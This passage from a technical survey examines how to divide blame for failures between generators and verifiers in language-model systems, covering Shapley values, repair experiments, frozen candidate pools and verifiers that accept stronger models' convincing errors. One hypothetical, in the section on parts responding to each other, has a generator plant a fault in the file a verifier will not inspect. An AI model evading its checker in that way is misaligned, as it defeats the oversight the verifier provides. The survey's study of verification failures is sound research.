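|---|---|---|
| Verifier first | 16.8 | 22.0 |
| Generator first | 38.9 | Almost 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 27.8 | 11.0 |

In the top row, which divides failures into coverage loss and selection loss, the verifier accounts for 57% of the failures. In the second row, it accounts for almost none. The rows differ only in how they assign the 22.0 points of selection loss. Either repair would recover those points, so they are credited to whichever repair comes first. The coverage and selection split is a sensible convention for someone choosing a verifier for a fixed set of candidates, but a poor guide for someone about to replace the generator.

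The bottom row contains the Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for sharing a total among players. Let v(S) be the system's success rate when the parts in the set S have been replaced with better ones. With n parts, the share of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't include i. The second bracket is what part i adds once the parts in S have been replaced. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly those parts come before i. With two parts, the formula is just the average of the two orders.

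For a single failure, *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) gives a group of components the value 1 if its members could have prevented the recorded violation by acting differently, and 0 otherwise. Components outside the group are assumed to repeat what they did in the recorded run. The paper contrasts this backward-looking measure with a forward-looking one, which considers every run the system could produce.

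In their forward-looking example, Alice, Bob and Charlie control railway switches and must keep a train off a closed track. Alice can do it alone, while Bob and Charlie can do it only together. The Shapley values are 2/3 for Alice and 1/6 each for Bob and Charlie. A generator with two verifiers has the same structure when one acceptance is enough for a program to pass. The generator could have prevented the failure alone by writing a correct program, while the verifiers could have prevented it only by both rejecting the incorrect one.

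| System, after every verifier accepted a wrong program | Part | But-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | Generator | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| One verifier | Verifier | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two verifiers, either can block | Generator | Yes | 1 | 1/3 |
| Two verifiers, either can block | Each verifier | Yes | 1 | 1/3 |
| Two verifiers, one acceptance is enough | Generator | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |
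| Two verifiers, one acceptance is enough | Each verifier | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The running example's Shapley values follow from the rows for one verifier. They assign the generator all 16.8 points of coverage loss and half of the 22.0 points of selection loss, and they assign the verifier the other half of the selection loss.

### For and against the Shapley value

The main argument for the Shapley value is a uniqueness theorem. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove a version of it for teams of agents that act over time. They measure the loss as the gap between the team's performance and the best it could have achieved. The Shapley value is the only method that meets three conditions:

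- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole loss.
- **Symmetry:** two agents whose improvement always makes the same difference get equal shares.
- **Contribution monotonicity:** an agent's share depends only on what its improvement would add to each group of other improved agents, and doesn't fall if those amounts rise.

The split between coverage and selection meets the first condition but not the second, because it blames the verifier for every failure that either part could have prevented.

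Blaming each agent for the loss it could have prevented alone works worse than using the Shapley value. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested both methods on four agents that would have earned a reward if enough of them had chosen a certain action, but none did. When one agent was enough, each could have prevented the whole loss, so the first method assigned blame totaling four times the loss. When two were needed, no agent could have changed the outcome alone, so none received blame. The Shapley value assigned blame totaling exactly the loss in every version.

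However, the Shapley value has a serious defect as an incentive. Triantafyllou and colleagues want a method that never gives an agent more blame for improving the team's result while the other agents stay the same. They call this property performance monotonicity, and the Shapley value lacks it. In their test, one agent moved through a grid, and a second agent could override its moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent planned its overrides using a model of the first. Its Shapley blame was not lowest when that model was accurate, so the method didn't reward it for responding well to its actual partner.

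In an invented example, a system produces one candidate per task and earns 1 point for a correct output, loses 1 for a wrong output and gets nothing for abstaining. Over 100 tasks, the running example's generator and verifier produce 27 correct outputs and 14 wrong ones, for a score of 13. A stricter verifier that accepts 70% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones raises the score to 17.5, but the verifier's Shapley blame also rises, from 13.5 points to 21.3. Half of the calculation assumes a perfect generator, which gives the verifier no wrong answers to catch, so greater strictness only makes it reject more correct ones. The team would therefore penalise the verifier for being strict, even though strictness raises the score with the actual generator.

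Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy performance monotonicity together with efficiency, symmetry and giving no blame to agents whose improvement never matters. They propose a compromise called average participation, which divides each group's possible gain equally among the members who matter, then averages over all groups of agents. It satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity but leaves part of the loss unassigned. In the running example, it would assign 19.4 points to the generator and 13.8 to the verifier, leaving 5.6 unassigned.

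The Shapley value can also blame a part for more points than replacing that part alone would recover. Suppose a new generator writes in a format that only a new verifier can read, and using both would recover 10 points. The Shapley value assigns 5 points to each part, although replacing either one alone would recover nothing.

Blame is also harder to divide when the rates are uncertain. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that using estimates of the agents' behaviour in the formula typically blamed an agent too much, and more so as the estimates got worse. Their cautious alternative gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with the data. If we know only that the running example's false acceptance rate is between 0.1 and 0.3, this rule would assign 6.9 points to the verifier and 23.7 to the generator. At the true rate of 0.2, that would leave 8.3 points unassigned.

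### What the parts are compared with

These figures all depend on the replacements used. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit. It divides an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, all run at first by the small model Llama3-8b-instruct. It then measures the success rate with another model running each of the 16 possible subsets of modules, and calculates Shapley values from those rates. A module's value is therefore the benefit of replacing Llama3-8b-instruct in that module. A low value could mean that the module doesn't matter, that the small model already handled it well, or that the new model handled it no better.

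In the running example, the generator gets 72% of the blame because it is compared with one that never errs. Suppose instead that the best available replacement is right on 40% of attempts, up from 30%, and that a perfect verifier is still available. Replacing both parts would raise success from 61.1% to 92.2%. The Shapley values of that gain are 10.0 percentage points for the generator and 21.1 for the verifier, so the verifier now gets more of the blame, although the system that failed has not changed.

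In *More Is Not Always Better* (May 2026), Liu tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to a language-model agent, comparing each addition with its absence. Apart from the tools, each addition was a block of instructions, such as a request to plan before acting or to evaluate the last step. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several documents, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

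| Component | Shapley value on HotpotQA | Shapley value on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Planning has a negative value on both benchmarks, and the 95% confidence interval for HotpotQA, from −0.055 to −0.003, excludes zero. Values can be negative here because adding an instruction can make an agent worse, unlike in the calculations of Triantafyllou and colleagues, where agents switch to the best available behaviour. Reflection, the component most like a verifier, had almost no value on one benchmark and the second-highest value of any component on the other.

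An average over combinations can hide what happens in a particular one. In Liu's full results for HotpotQA, adding planning lowered the score in 15 of 16 cases. In the other case, where the agent already had tools, memory and structured reasoning, planning raised the score from 0.183 to 0.210, though a difference that small on 100 questions may be chance. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, planning helped in 4 of 16 cases, and its Shapley value, calculated from Liu's scores, is about −0.023.

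Structured reasoning and reflection interact more clearly. When each was added separately to tool use in the 8B model, the HotpotQA score fell from 0.284 to 0.217 with structured reasoning and 0.212 with reflection. Adding both lowered it only to 0.271. Someone deciding whether to keep a component needs the comparison for the system they have, but the Shapley value averages that comparison with 15 others.

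The large value for tool use is partly an artefact, because the instructions for using tools also told the agent how to submit an answer, and agents without them had no standard way to finish. Liu acknowledges this and notes that the 70B and GSM8K results each come from a single run. On the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone scored 0.396 and all five components scored 0.398, so the extra components did not hurt performance as they had with the 8B model.

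### When parts respond to each other

In many systems the generator and the verifier act several times, each responding to what the other has done, so changing an early action also changes the later ones. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows that this can produce false causes, even under a newer version of the Halpern–Pearl definition that only lets contingencies hold variables at their actual values.

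In one of their examples, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches, then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. If the assassin's action is held fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. The same would happen if a generator could see which of two files a verifier was going to inspect and planted a fault in the other. It would be a mistake to blame the verifier for inspecting the wrong file, because it would have missed the fault either way.

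They solve this by tracking what each agent knew when it acted. They start with a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. An action in this set belongs to the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the alternative history. Otherwise, it is part of the contingency. The bodyguard's choice is then excluded, because changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim.

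A related problem is that, under Chockler and Halpern's formula, an agent could reduce its responsibility by planning more wrongdoing. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink and would have poisoned it later if the first attempt hadn't been made. Preventing the death requires two changes, so the assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Without the backup plan, it would have been 1. Similarly, a coding agent that would have repeated its error at the next step would look less responsible than one that would have erred only once. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving an agent's own contingent actions out of the count, which gives the assassin a degree of 1 in both cases.

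One study tested the definitions on a card game between two teams of two, looking for the plays that caused a team not to win. In most games where the team made 12 plays, the Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly counted at least two of them as parts of causes, and the but-for test wrongly counted at least three. Correcting such errors changed the players' combined degrees of responsibility, with a maximum change of between 50% and 112% depending on the attribution method. One short game that ended in a 0–0 draw had 19 distinct combinations of causes and contingencies. The larger share of responsibility moved from one player to the other as the method took more of this information into account.

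These calculations assume complete knowledge of how each agent decides and of every chance event in the run, and they require too much computation for large systems. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) reduces both demands by searching selectively for causes and averaging over the chance events that could have produced the recorded run. This search almost always came closer to the exact answer than simpler methods did. But when the record left too many possibilities open, even unlimited computing might not have produced a good estimate. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a transcript alone doesn't determine what a generator would have written if the verifier had responded differently.

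## Experiments that replace one part with a perfect one

Counterfactual substitution requires a better part, and building one just for the experiment would be expensive. Researchers have instead had people do the part's work or used the answer key as a perfect verifier.

### Repairing a captioning system by hand

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that writes captions for images. It has three components:

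- A visual detector lists words for what it recognises in the image, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
- A language model, which has no access to the image, turns the words into 500 likely captions.
- A reranker compares the captions with the image and returns the best match.

The detector and the language model together act as the generator, and the reranker is the verifier.

The researchers hired workers on a crowdsourcing platform to repair the components' outputs for 1,000 images. Workers first rated the original captions, and a caption counted as satisfactory if a majority gave it at least 4 out of 5. Workers then corrected one component's output, for example by removing objects that the detector had wrongly listed. The researchers ran the remaining components on the corrected output and had workers rate the new captions. Each repair imitated something a better component could do. Workers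 who checked the language model's captions didn't see the image, because the language model doesn't receive it as input either.

| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker, but improving the reranker helped more. The full set of repairs and ratings cost $1,850, far less than building three better components.

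Some repairs made the captions worse. When workers corrected only the detector's verbs, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only its nouns raised the share to 69.1%, more than correcting both did. The language model often couldn't interpret the corrected verbs and wrote captions such as "A woman holding an office".

In another case, the detector listed a computer that didn't belong in the caption for an image of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Without the computer in the list, the language model assigned too low a probability to a bear in glasses and wrote about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues note that such failures can occur when designers tune later components to compensate for earlier ones. The drop for verbs is only seven images in 1,000, so the individual cases are better evidence than the totals.

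The repairs were also imperfect, to different degrees. For the language model, workers could only delete captions that were nonsensical or badly worded, not write new ones, so the 3% gain is weak evidence of what a much better language model would achieve. For one image, the detector correctly listed a horse, but none of the language model's captions described the unusual scene.

For the reranker, workers chose from its ten highest-ranked captions. At least one was a good fit for 80.8% of images, which leaves a coverage loss of 19.2 points and a selection loss of 23.0. The workers' choices recovered only 15.8 points of the selection loss, perhaps because people disagree about which captions are satisfactory. The coverage loss may also be overestimated, since the other 490 captions could have included a good one. Nushi and colleagues suggest also testing imperfect repairs, by applying only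 some of the workers' corrections, because a flawless component is often impossible to build.

### Giving an image checker the right facts

In *WorldFact-Bench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment inside a verifier. Their AI agent judges whether an image contradicts real-world facts. For example, a film poster might credit an actor who wasn't in the film. The agent has to identify what the image shows (the entity), choose a detail to check (the attribute), search for evidence and compare it with the image.

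The test set contains 1,000 pairs, each with a real image and a copy with one fact altered. The agent sees one image at a time and gets a pair right only if it accepts the original and rejects the copy. Chen and colleagues gave the agent the correct entity, attribute or evidence, or all three. The last column of the table covers 281 "direct" pairs, in which the image explicitly shows the detail to check, such as the order of letters on a keyboard, and its context.

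| Information supplied | All pairs correct | Direct pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 25.3% |
| Entity | 23.7% | 22.6% |
| Attribute | 31.9% | 25.9% |
| Evidence | 50.0% | 36.5% |
| All three | 74.9% | 69.2% |

Telling the agent what it was looking at lowered its accuracy on direct pairs from 25.3% to 22.6%, a difference of about seven pairs that may be chance. On direct pairs, the effects of supplying each of the three pieces of information separately add up to about 9 points, but supplying all three together added 44. An analyst who tried them one at a time would conclude that neither the entity nor the attribute mattered for these pairs, and would greatly underestimate what the agent could do with complete information.

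By contrast, the separate gains from perfecting a generator and perfecting a verifier overlap, so they add up to more than the joint gain. In the captioning system, the separate gains added up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1 points. A new system may not show any of these patterns, so an experimenter has to test combinations of repairs as well as single ones.

Labeling each image by coin toss would get 25% of pairs right, so the unaided agent did worse than chance overall and no better than chance on direct pairs. It scored so low because it gave both images the same label in 74% of pairs, which always makes the pair wrong.

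Even with all three pieces of information, the agent failed on a quarter of the pairs. Chen and colleagues examined 200 failures of the unaided agent, 50 from each of four classes of question. On direct pairs, misreading the image and misapplying a rule each accounted for 30% of these failures. In one case, the altered image showed a pressure gauge with a mark changed from 3000 to 3500. The agent correctly chose to check the numbers on the dial but overlooked the change. Chen and colleagues caution that their substitutions measure changes in the agent's predictions and don't fully identify the causes of its errors.

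### Freezing the candidates

A repair to an early component changes everything after it, so the experimenter has to rerun the system. This is unnecessary when the verifier acts last and only chooses among finished candidates. The experimenter can store the candidates once, as a frozen candidate pool, and try any number of verifiers on them:

1. Have the generator produce N candidates for each task, and store them all.
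2. Grade every candidate with the ground-truth check, and keep the grades hidden from the verifiers.
3. Calculate coverage, which is also an oracle verifier's success rate.
4. Run each verifier on the stored candidates, and record how often its choice is correct.
5. Subtract each verifier's success rate from coverage to get its selection loss.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) helped establish this kind of analysis in *Large Language Monkeys*. They sampled many answers to each problem and measured separately how often at least one answer was correct (coverage) and how often a selection method picked a correct one. Coverage kept rising with more samples, but majority voting and selection by reward models (models trained to score answers) stopped improving after several hundred samples.

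With a frozen pool, any difference between two verifiers' results must come from selection, since they chose from the same candidates. Researchers can also use the same pool to estimate the results with fewer candidates. Galanti and colleagues do this by averaging the results over all subsets of a given size.

Comparing results from different pools can produce impossible figures. In one experiment on LiveCodeBench, a model that used its own tests to choose among eight programs succeeded on 37.2% of tasks. The coverage reported for the same model with 50 programs was only 35.4%, but no verifier can exceed the coverage of the pool it chooses from.

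A frozen pool allows a perfect verifier but not a perfect generator, so experiments on one always repair the verifier first. Another experiment by Galanti and colleagues shows that this can be misleading. They weakened a generator by compressing a 27-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to about one. On BigCodeBench, its success rate with a single attempt fell from 26.7% to 19.2%. With 50 attempts, coverage hardly changed (70.8% before and 72.3% after), but success when selecting with the visible tests fell from 67.0% to 63.4%. The selection loss therefore rose from 3.8 to 8.9 points, although only the generator had changed. On the three other benchmarks, the selection loss changed by no more than half a point.

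### How much of the selection loss is recoverable

Weaver, a method developed by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, shows how much of an oracle verifier's gain an actual verifier can sometimes achieve. It combines 33 reward models and language-model judges, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. It estimates their reliability mostly without an answer key, from how often they agree. Suppose two verifiers have true acceptance rates τ₁ and τ₂ and false acceptance rates f₁ and f₂, and a proportion p of responses is correct. If the verifiers err independently, then

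P(both accept) = pτ₁τ₂ + (1 − p)f₁f₂

The left side is observable, and we can estimate p from correct labels for about 1% of the questions. Each pair of verifiers gives another equation of this kind, and with enough equations the method can estimate all the acceptance rates. In practice, the verifiers' errors are not fully independent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues think extra verifiers help less and less partly because verifiers share biases on hard questions.

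They tested Weaver on 100 responses per question from Llama 3.3 70B and averaged the results over four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The last column below shows what share of the possible improvement over a random response each method achieved.

| Selection method | Success | Selection loss | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% | 23.5 | 0% |
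| Average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% | 22.8 | 3% |
| Majority voting | 72.2% | 19.7 | 16% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 4.2 | 82% |
| Oracle verifier | 91.9% | 0 | 100% |

Weaver recovered 15.5 of the 19.7 points that majority voting lost, so most of that loss came from a poor choice of verifier, not from correct answers being inherently impossible to recognise.

The table also shows why random choice is a fairer baseline than zero. On questions with at least one correct response, majority voting chose a correct one 79% of the time, but random choice would have done so 74% of the time because most responses were correct.

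### Separating bad tests from bad use of tests

When a model writes its own tests, selection loss can come from uninformative tests or from selection errors. To measure the two separately, Galanti and colleagues add an intermediate step between the actual verifier and the oracle. They record which tests each program passes and fails, and call this pattern its signature. They then imagine a selector that always chooses the best signature but can't distinguish between programs that share it. This splits failures three ways:

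- **Generation failure:** the coverage loss.
- **Test-discrimination failure:** the gap between coverage and the success rate of the imagined selector. Only better tests could close it.
- **Aggregation failure:** the gap between the imagined selector and the actual one. A better selection rule could close it with the same tests.

Suppose a model writes five programs for a task and only program A is correct. The model also writes three tests, but one of them is mistaken, and A fails it. Program B gets the same test results as A, and the other three programs pass all three tests.

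An oracle would choose A. The imagined selector would choose the signature that A and B share, and be right half the time. A rule that favours programs passing the most tests would always be wrong. The loss on this task is therefore half discrimination failure and half aggregation failure.

The actual selector in the experiment was CodeT, an existing method that looks for groups of programs whose test results agree. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote 500 programs per task and the tests that CodeT used. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ grade programs with more thorough tests than the original HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. Each row adds up to 100%, apart from rounding.

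| Benchmark | Success | Aggregation failure | Discrimination failure | Generation failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 57.1% |

On BigCodeBench, tests that couldn't tell programs apart cost almost as much as the absence of a correct program.

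One way to improve poor tests is to have a stronger model write them. Galanti and colleagues tried this by replacing the 7-billion-parameter test writer with a 32-billion-parameter one and keeping the same candidate programs. CodeT's accuracy changed by only 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 points on HumanEval+, whereas a perfect verifier would have raised it by 13.2 and 9.7 points. The comparison didn't cover BigCodeBench, where discrimination failures were most common, so the result may not hold there. It also left out LiveCodeBench, because the researchers hadn't kept those candidate programs and generating new ones would have made the comparison unfair.

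Changing the selection rule sometimes helped more. With 50 programs per task on MBPP+, CodeT scored 6.1 points higher than counting passed tests for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.4 points higher for the 7-billion-parameter model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

### Correct answers that appear only once

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, used a frozen pool to study why verifiers miss correct answers. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 441 geometry problems, most of which a specialised solver had failed to solve. Given each problem and a text description of its figure, the model wrote 16 derivations, each ending in a numerical answer. A second model, trained to predict whether a derivation's final answer was correct, scored each derivation. The system then added up the scores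 of the derivations that reached the same answer and returned the answer with the highest total, a method called weighted voting.

A single derivation gave the correct answer 24.2% of the time. At least one of 16 derivations gave the correct answer on 68.9% of problems, but weighted voting chose it on only 38.0%. The coverage loss (problems where no derivation was correct) and the selection loss (problems where voting missed an available correct answer) were both about 31 points.

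This even split depends on the number of samples. With eight derivations per problem, coverage was 60.3% and success was 37.9%, so selection accounted for 36% of failures. Doubling the number of derivations raised that share to 50%, but success stayed almost the same because nearly all the newly covered problems changed from coverage losses to selection losses.

The verifier did worst when the correct answer was rare. The table gives success rates by the number of derivations that reached the correct answer. The last column is the chance of picking a correct derivation at random.

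| Correct derivations out of 16 | Weighted voting | Highest-scored derivation | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 14.8% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 26.6% | 12.5% |
| 3 or more | 75.6% | 67.7% | 45.7% |

When only one derivation was correct, weighted voting did slightly worse than random choice, because a correct answer with one vote usually loses to a wrong answer with several. Returning the highest-scored derivation did more than twice as well as random choice here, so the scores contained useful information that voting discarded. When the correct answer appeared at least three times, voting did better. The way the system combined the verifier's scores therefore caused some of the loss attributed to the verifier, much like the aggregation failures in the coding study.

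The choice of baseline again changes how good the verifier looks. Weighted voting found the correct answer on 55% of the problems where the model had produced it. But it achieved only 31% of the possible improvement over choosing a derivation at random, and 13% of the possible improvement over unweighted majority voting, which needs no verifier.

Replacing either part with a larger model helped far less than perfecting it would have. A 14-billion-parameter generator raised coverage by 2.8 points and success by 0.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 2.5). On another set of 184 problems, a 32-billion-parameter verifier raised success from 53.4% to 57.6%, recovering about a sixth of the selection loss. On a set of 81 problems, mixing candidates from two generators raised coverage from 80.3% to 81.0% but lowered success from 59.3% to 57.9%.

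### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An oracle verifier is only as accurate as the ground-truth check it uses. The geometry study counted a candidate as correct if its final number was correct, regardless of how the model reached it. Yue and Qu therefore selected one of the model's derivations that reached the correct answer for each of 195 problems. They asked GPT-5.4 whether each derivation followed from the given facts, without revealing whether its answer was correct. GPT-5.4 judged 12 derivations to be supported, 181 to be faulty and 2 to be uncertain. Common faults included invented geometric relations and theorems applied where their conditions didn't hold.

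Human reviewers agreed with the model on all 20 verdicts they checked, and a second model gave the same verdict on 33 of 34. The first model may still have been too strict, since about 12% of the faults it found concerned figure details that the text description didn't specify. The audit also covered only one derivation per problem, chosen partly for its high score, so it doesn't show how many sound derivations the pool contained.

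Even so, the result casts doubt on the even split between coverage loss and selection loss. A verifier that passes over one of these derivations has made a mistake if the task is to give a correct number, but not if the task is to prove the answer. When a proof is required, any problem with no sound derivation among the candidates counts as coverage loss. Stricter grading could therefore shift much of the blame from the verifier to the generator, even though the candidates and the verifier's choices would stay the same.

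### When the verifier shapes the candidates

A frozen pool can't represent a system in which the verifier's choices affect what the generator writes next. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied such a system with 7-billion-parameter models in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. The generator proposes several partial solutions, the verifier keeps the most promising, and the generator extends those by another step.

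To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues had the generator complete each partial solution 4 or 16 times, depending on the benchmark. They counted the partial solution as valid if any completion reached the correct answer. They attributed a failure to generation if no valid partial solution was available at some step, and to selection if valid ones were available but the verifier kept none. By this count, selection caused 77% to 89% of the failures.

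Under this method, the same search can count as both a selection failure and a generation failure, because once the verifier has dropped every valid partial solution, later steps may have none either. The result then depends on which condition takes priority. Testing only a few completions can also miss a valid partial solution. If a valid one leads to the correct answer 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that 16 completions all fail and an 81% chance that 4 do. Such misses inflate the count of generation failures, while lucky completions of a faulty partial solution inflate the count of selection failures.

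A comparison with unguided sampling gives stronger evidence against the verifier. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, one type of verifier raised coverage by more than 20 points when the system produced a single complete solution. When the system produced 32, coverage was about 5 points lower than with 32 unguided samples from the same generator. On MATH, with another type of verifier, coverage was about 20 points lower. The verifier had removed partial solutions that would have led to correct answers. An analyst who looked only at the finished solutions would have blamed the generator for the lost coverage.

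The same difficulty arises with current agents that work on one problem for hundreds of steps. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, studied agents in which a controller assigns work to other model calls, stores their outputs and eventually submits one. They point out that a run in which no model call produces a correct proof can receive the same failing score as a run in which the controller has stored a correct proof but submits a flawed revision of it. Where they could grade the stored outputs independently, they checked whether any was correct and whether the controller submitted it.

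Dahal and colleagues compared two controllers that used the same workers and had the same allowance of model calls. One assesses progress, proposes options and weighs their costs in separate stages, while the other decides each action in a single step. On ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents reconstruct software, the staged controller scored 71.5% with GPT-5.5 and the single-step controller scored 63.7%. Across the study, the staged controller had higher coverage in most settings, meaning its runs contained a correct solution more often, but its improvement in choosing which solution to submit was uneven. Because the workers were the same, the higher coverage came from how the controller directed them, so coverage in such a system reflects the controller's decisions as well as the workers' ability.

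## Experiments that pair different generators with different verifiers

A verifier's false acceptance rate is an average over a particular set of wrong answers, so it can change with the generator, because different generators make different mistakes. The calculations so far have mostly treated the verifier's true and false acceptance rates as fixed. For instance, when we switched the running example to a generator that is right half the time, we still used a false acceptance rate of 20%.

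Researchers can use a crossed design, in which every verifier judges every generator's outputs, to test how much the false acceptance rate depends on the pairing. The results form a table with one row per verifier and one column per generator. If the rate depended only on the verifier, the figures in each row would be equal, apart from chance. If some generators also made more convincing errors than others, the columns would differ, but in the same way for every verifier. Differences that remain after accounting for the verifier, the generator and chance are specific to the pairing, and statisticians call them an interaction.

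### Better generators make less detectable errors

Zhou and colleagues used 15 language models as both generators and verifiers, on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model attempted each problem 64 times. The verifiers were given a problem and a solution, but no answer key, and reasoned about the solution before giving a verdict.

A strong generator fails mostly on hard problems, so comparing its errors directly with a weak generator's would mix the effect of the generator with the effect of problem difficulty. To avoid this, the researchers measured false acceptance only on problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. They drew one wrong answer per problem from each generator, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

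Verifiers generally accepted a larger share of wrong solutions when the generator was stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, which might explain part of the rise, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern in all three subjects. Acceptance rates for correct solutions were mostly above 70% and rose slightly with stronger generators.

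Zhou and colleagues' case studies suggest why a strong generator's errors are harder to detect. When a strong generator overlooks a case early on, the rest of its solution follows consistently from the mistake. Weak generators more often contradict themselves, which the verifier can notice. Verifiers also rejected more correct answers on hard problems, apparently because they often compared them with their own wrong answers. The false acceptance rate showed no clear trend with difficulty.

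This weakens the earlier conclusion that replacing the running example's generator with one that is right half the time would raise the ceiling from 65.9% to 81.8%. If the new generator's errors are convincing enough to raise the false acceptance rate from 0.2 to 0.47, the ceiling is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.235), or about 66%, and switching to the better generator gains nothing in the long run. The false acceptance rate would have to rise by a factor of 2.3 for this to happen, and Qwen2.5-72B's rose by a factor of 2.6 between the two generators above.

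Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, found a similar effect with a verifier from a different developer. They had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers that Qwen2.5 models of increasing size gave to school mathematics problems. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model, with no clear change above 7 billion. The models failed different sets of problems, so some of the increase may be because the larger models' errors were on harder problems.

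They then kept a 7-billion-parameter generator and changed the verifier, using harder mathematics problems. The false acceptance rate fell from 0.42 with GPT-4o-mini to between 0.05 and 0.09 with two stronger verifiers. One of these, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong. Even if it caught every error, it must therefore have rejected at least 11% of the correct answers. (What harder errors mean for spending on verifiers is a question for the section on oversight effort.)

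The generator also affects how good a verifier looks. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier was largest on medium-difficulty problems with weak or middling generators. The advantage shrank with strong generators because both verifiers missed most of their errors. A team that compared two verifiers only on a strong generator's outputs might conclude that the two were equally good.

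### Models that judge their own answers

Many systems use one model as both generator and verifier. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used 37 models and nine benchmarks to compare how models judge their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models in other families. Their main measure was verifier gain, the proportion of accepted solutions that are correct minus the generator's accuracy without the verifier. In the running example, the verifier gain is 65.9% minus 30%, or 35.9 percentage points.

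Models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from judging those of other model families. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. In both Qwen families for which Lu and colleagues could compare models before and after reasoning training, the training increased false acceptance in self-verification and the gain from judging other families' solutions.

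These averages can't show that the pairing is responsible. Suppose a strong model and a weak model each verify both models' outputs, and both accept 60% of the strong model's errors and 20% of the weak model's. The verifiers behave identically, so the difference in acceptance rates comes only from the generators. Yet the strong model seems biased towards its own outputs because it accepts more of its own errors than of the weak model's, and the weak model seems biased against its own for the opposite reason.

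Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were and found that verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from similar generators. This fits the idea that similar models share weaknesses, but strong models may resemble each other because they are strong. The gain from self-verification may also have been low because a second check had few errors left to find. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for older families.

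Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, used a regression to separate these effects. They studied six models that answer questions about medical images, on five datasets. Each model judged every wrong answer that any of the six had given, so every acceptance was a false acceptance. The models were not told which model had written each answer. This produced 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers, across 180 combinations of generator, verifier and dataset.

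The regression predicts the logarithm of the odds of acceptance as a sum:

log odds of acceptance = verifier + generator + dataset + own-error effect

The verifier term represents how permissive each verifier is in general, and the generator term represents how convincing each generator's errors are to all verifiers. Each verifier also has a separate own-error effect, which applies only when the generator is the same model. Further terms account for differences between questions, including questions that are unusually difficult for a particular verifier.

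The table gives each own-error effect as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of acceptance rise when the verifier wrote the answer. The last column converts the odds ratio to a percentage, assuming the verifier would accept half of comparable errors by other models.

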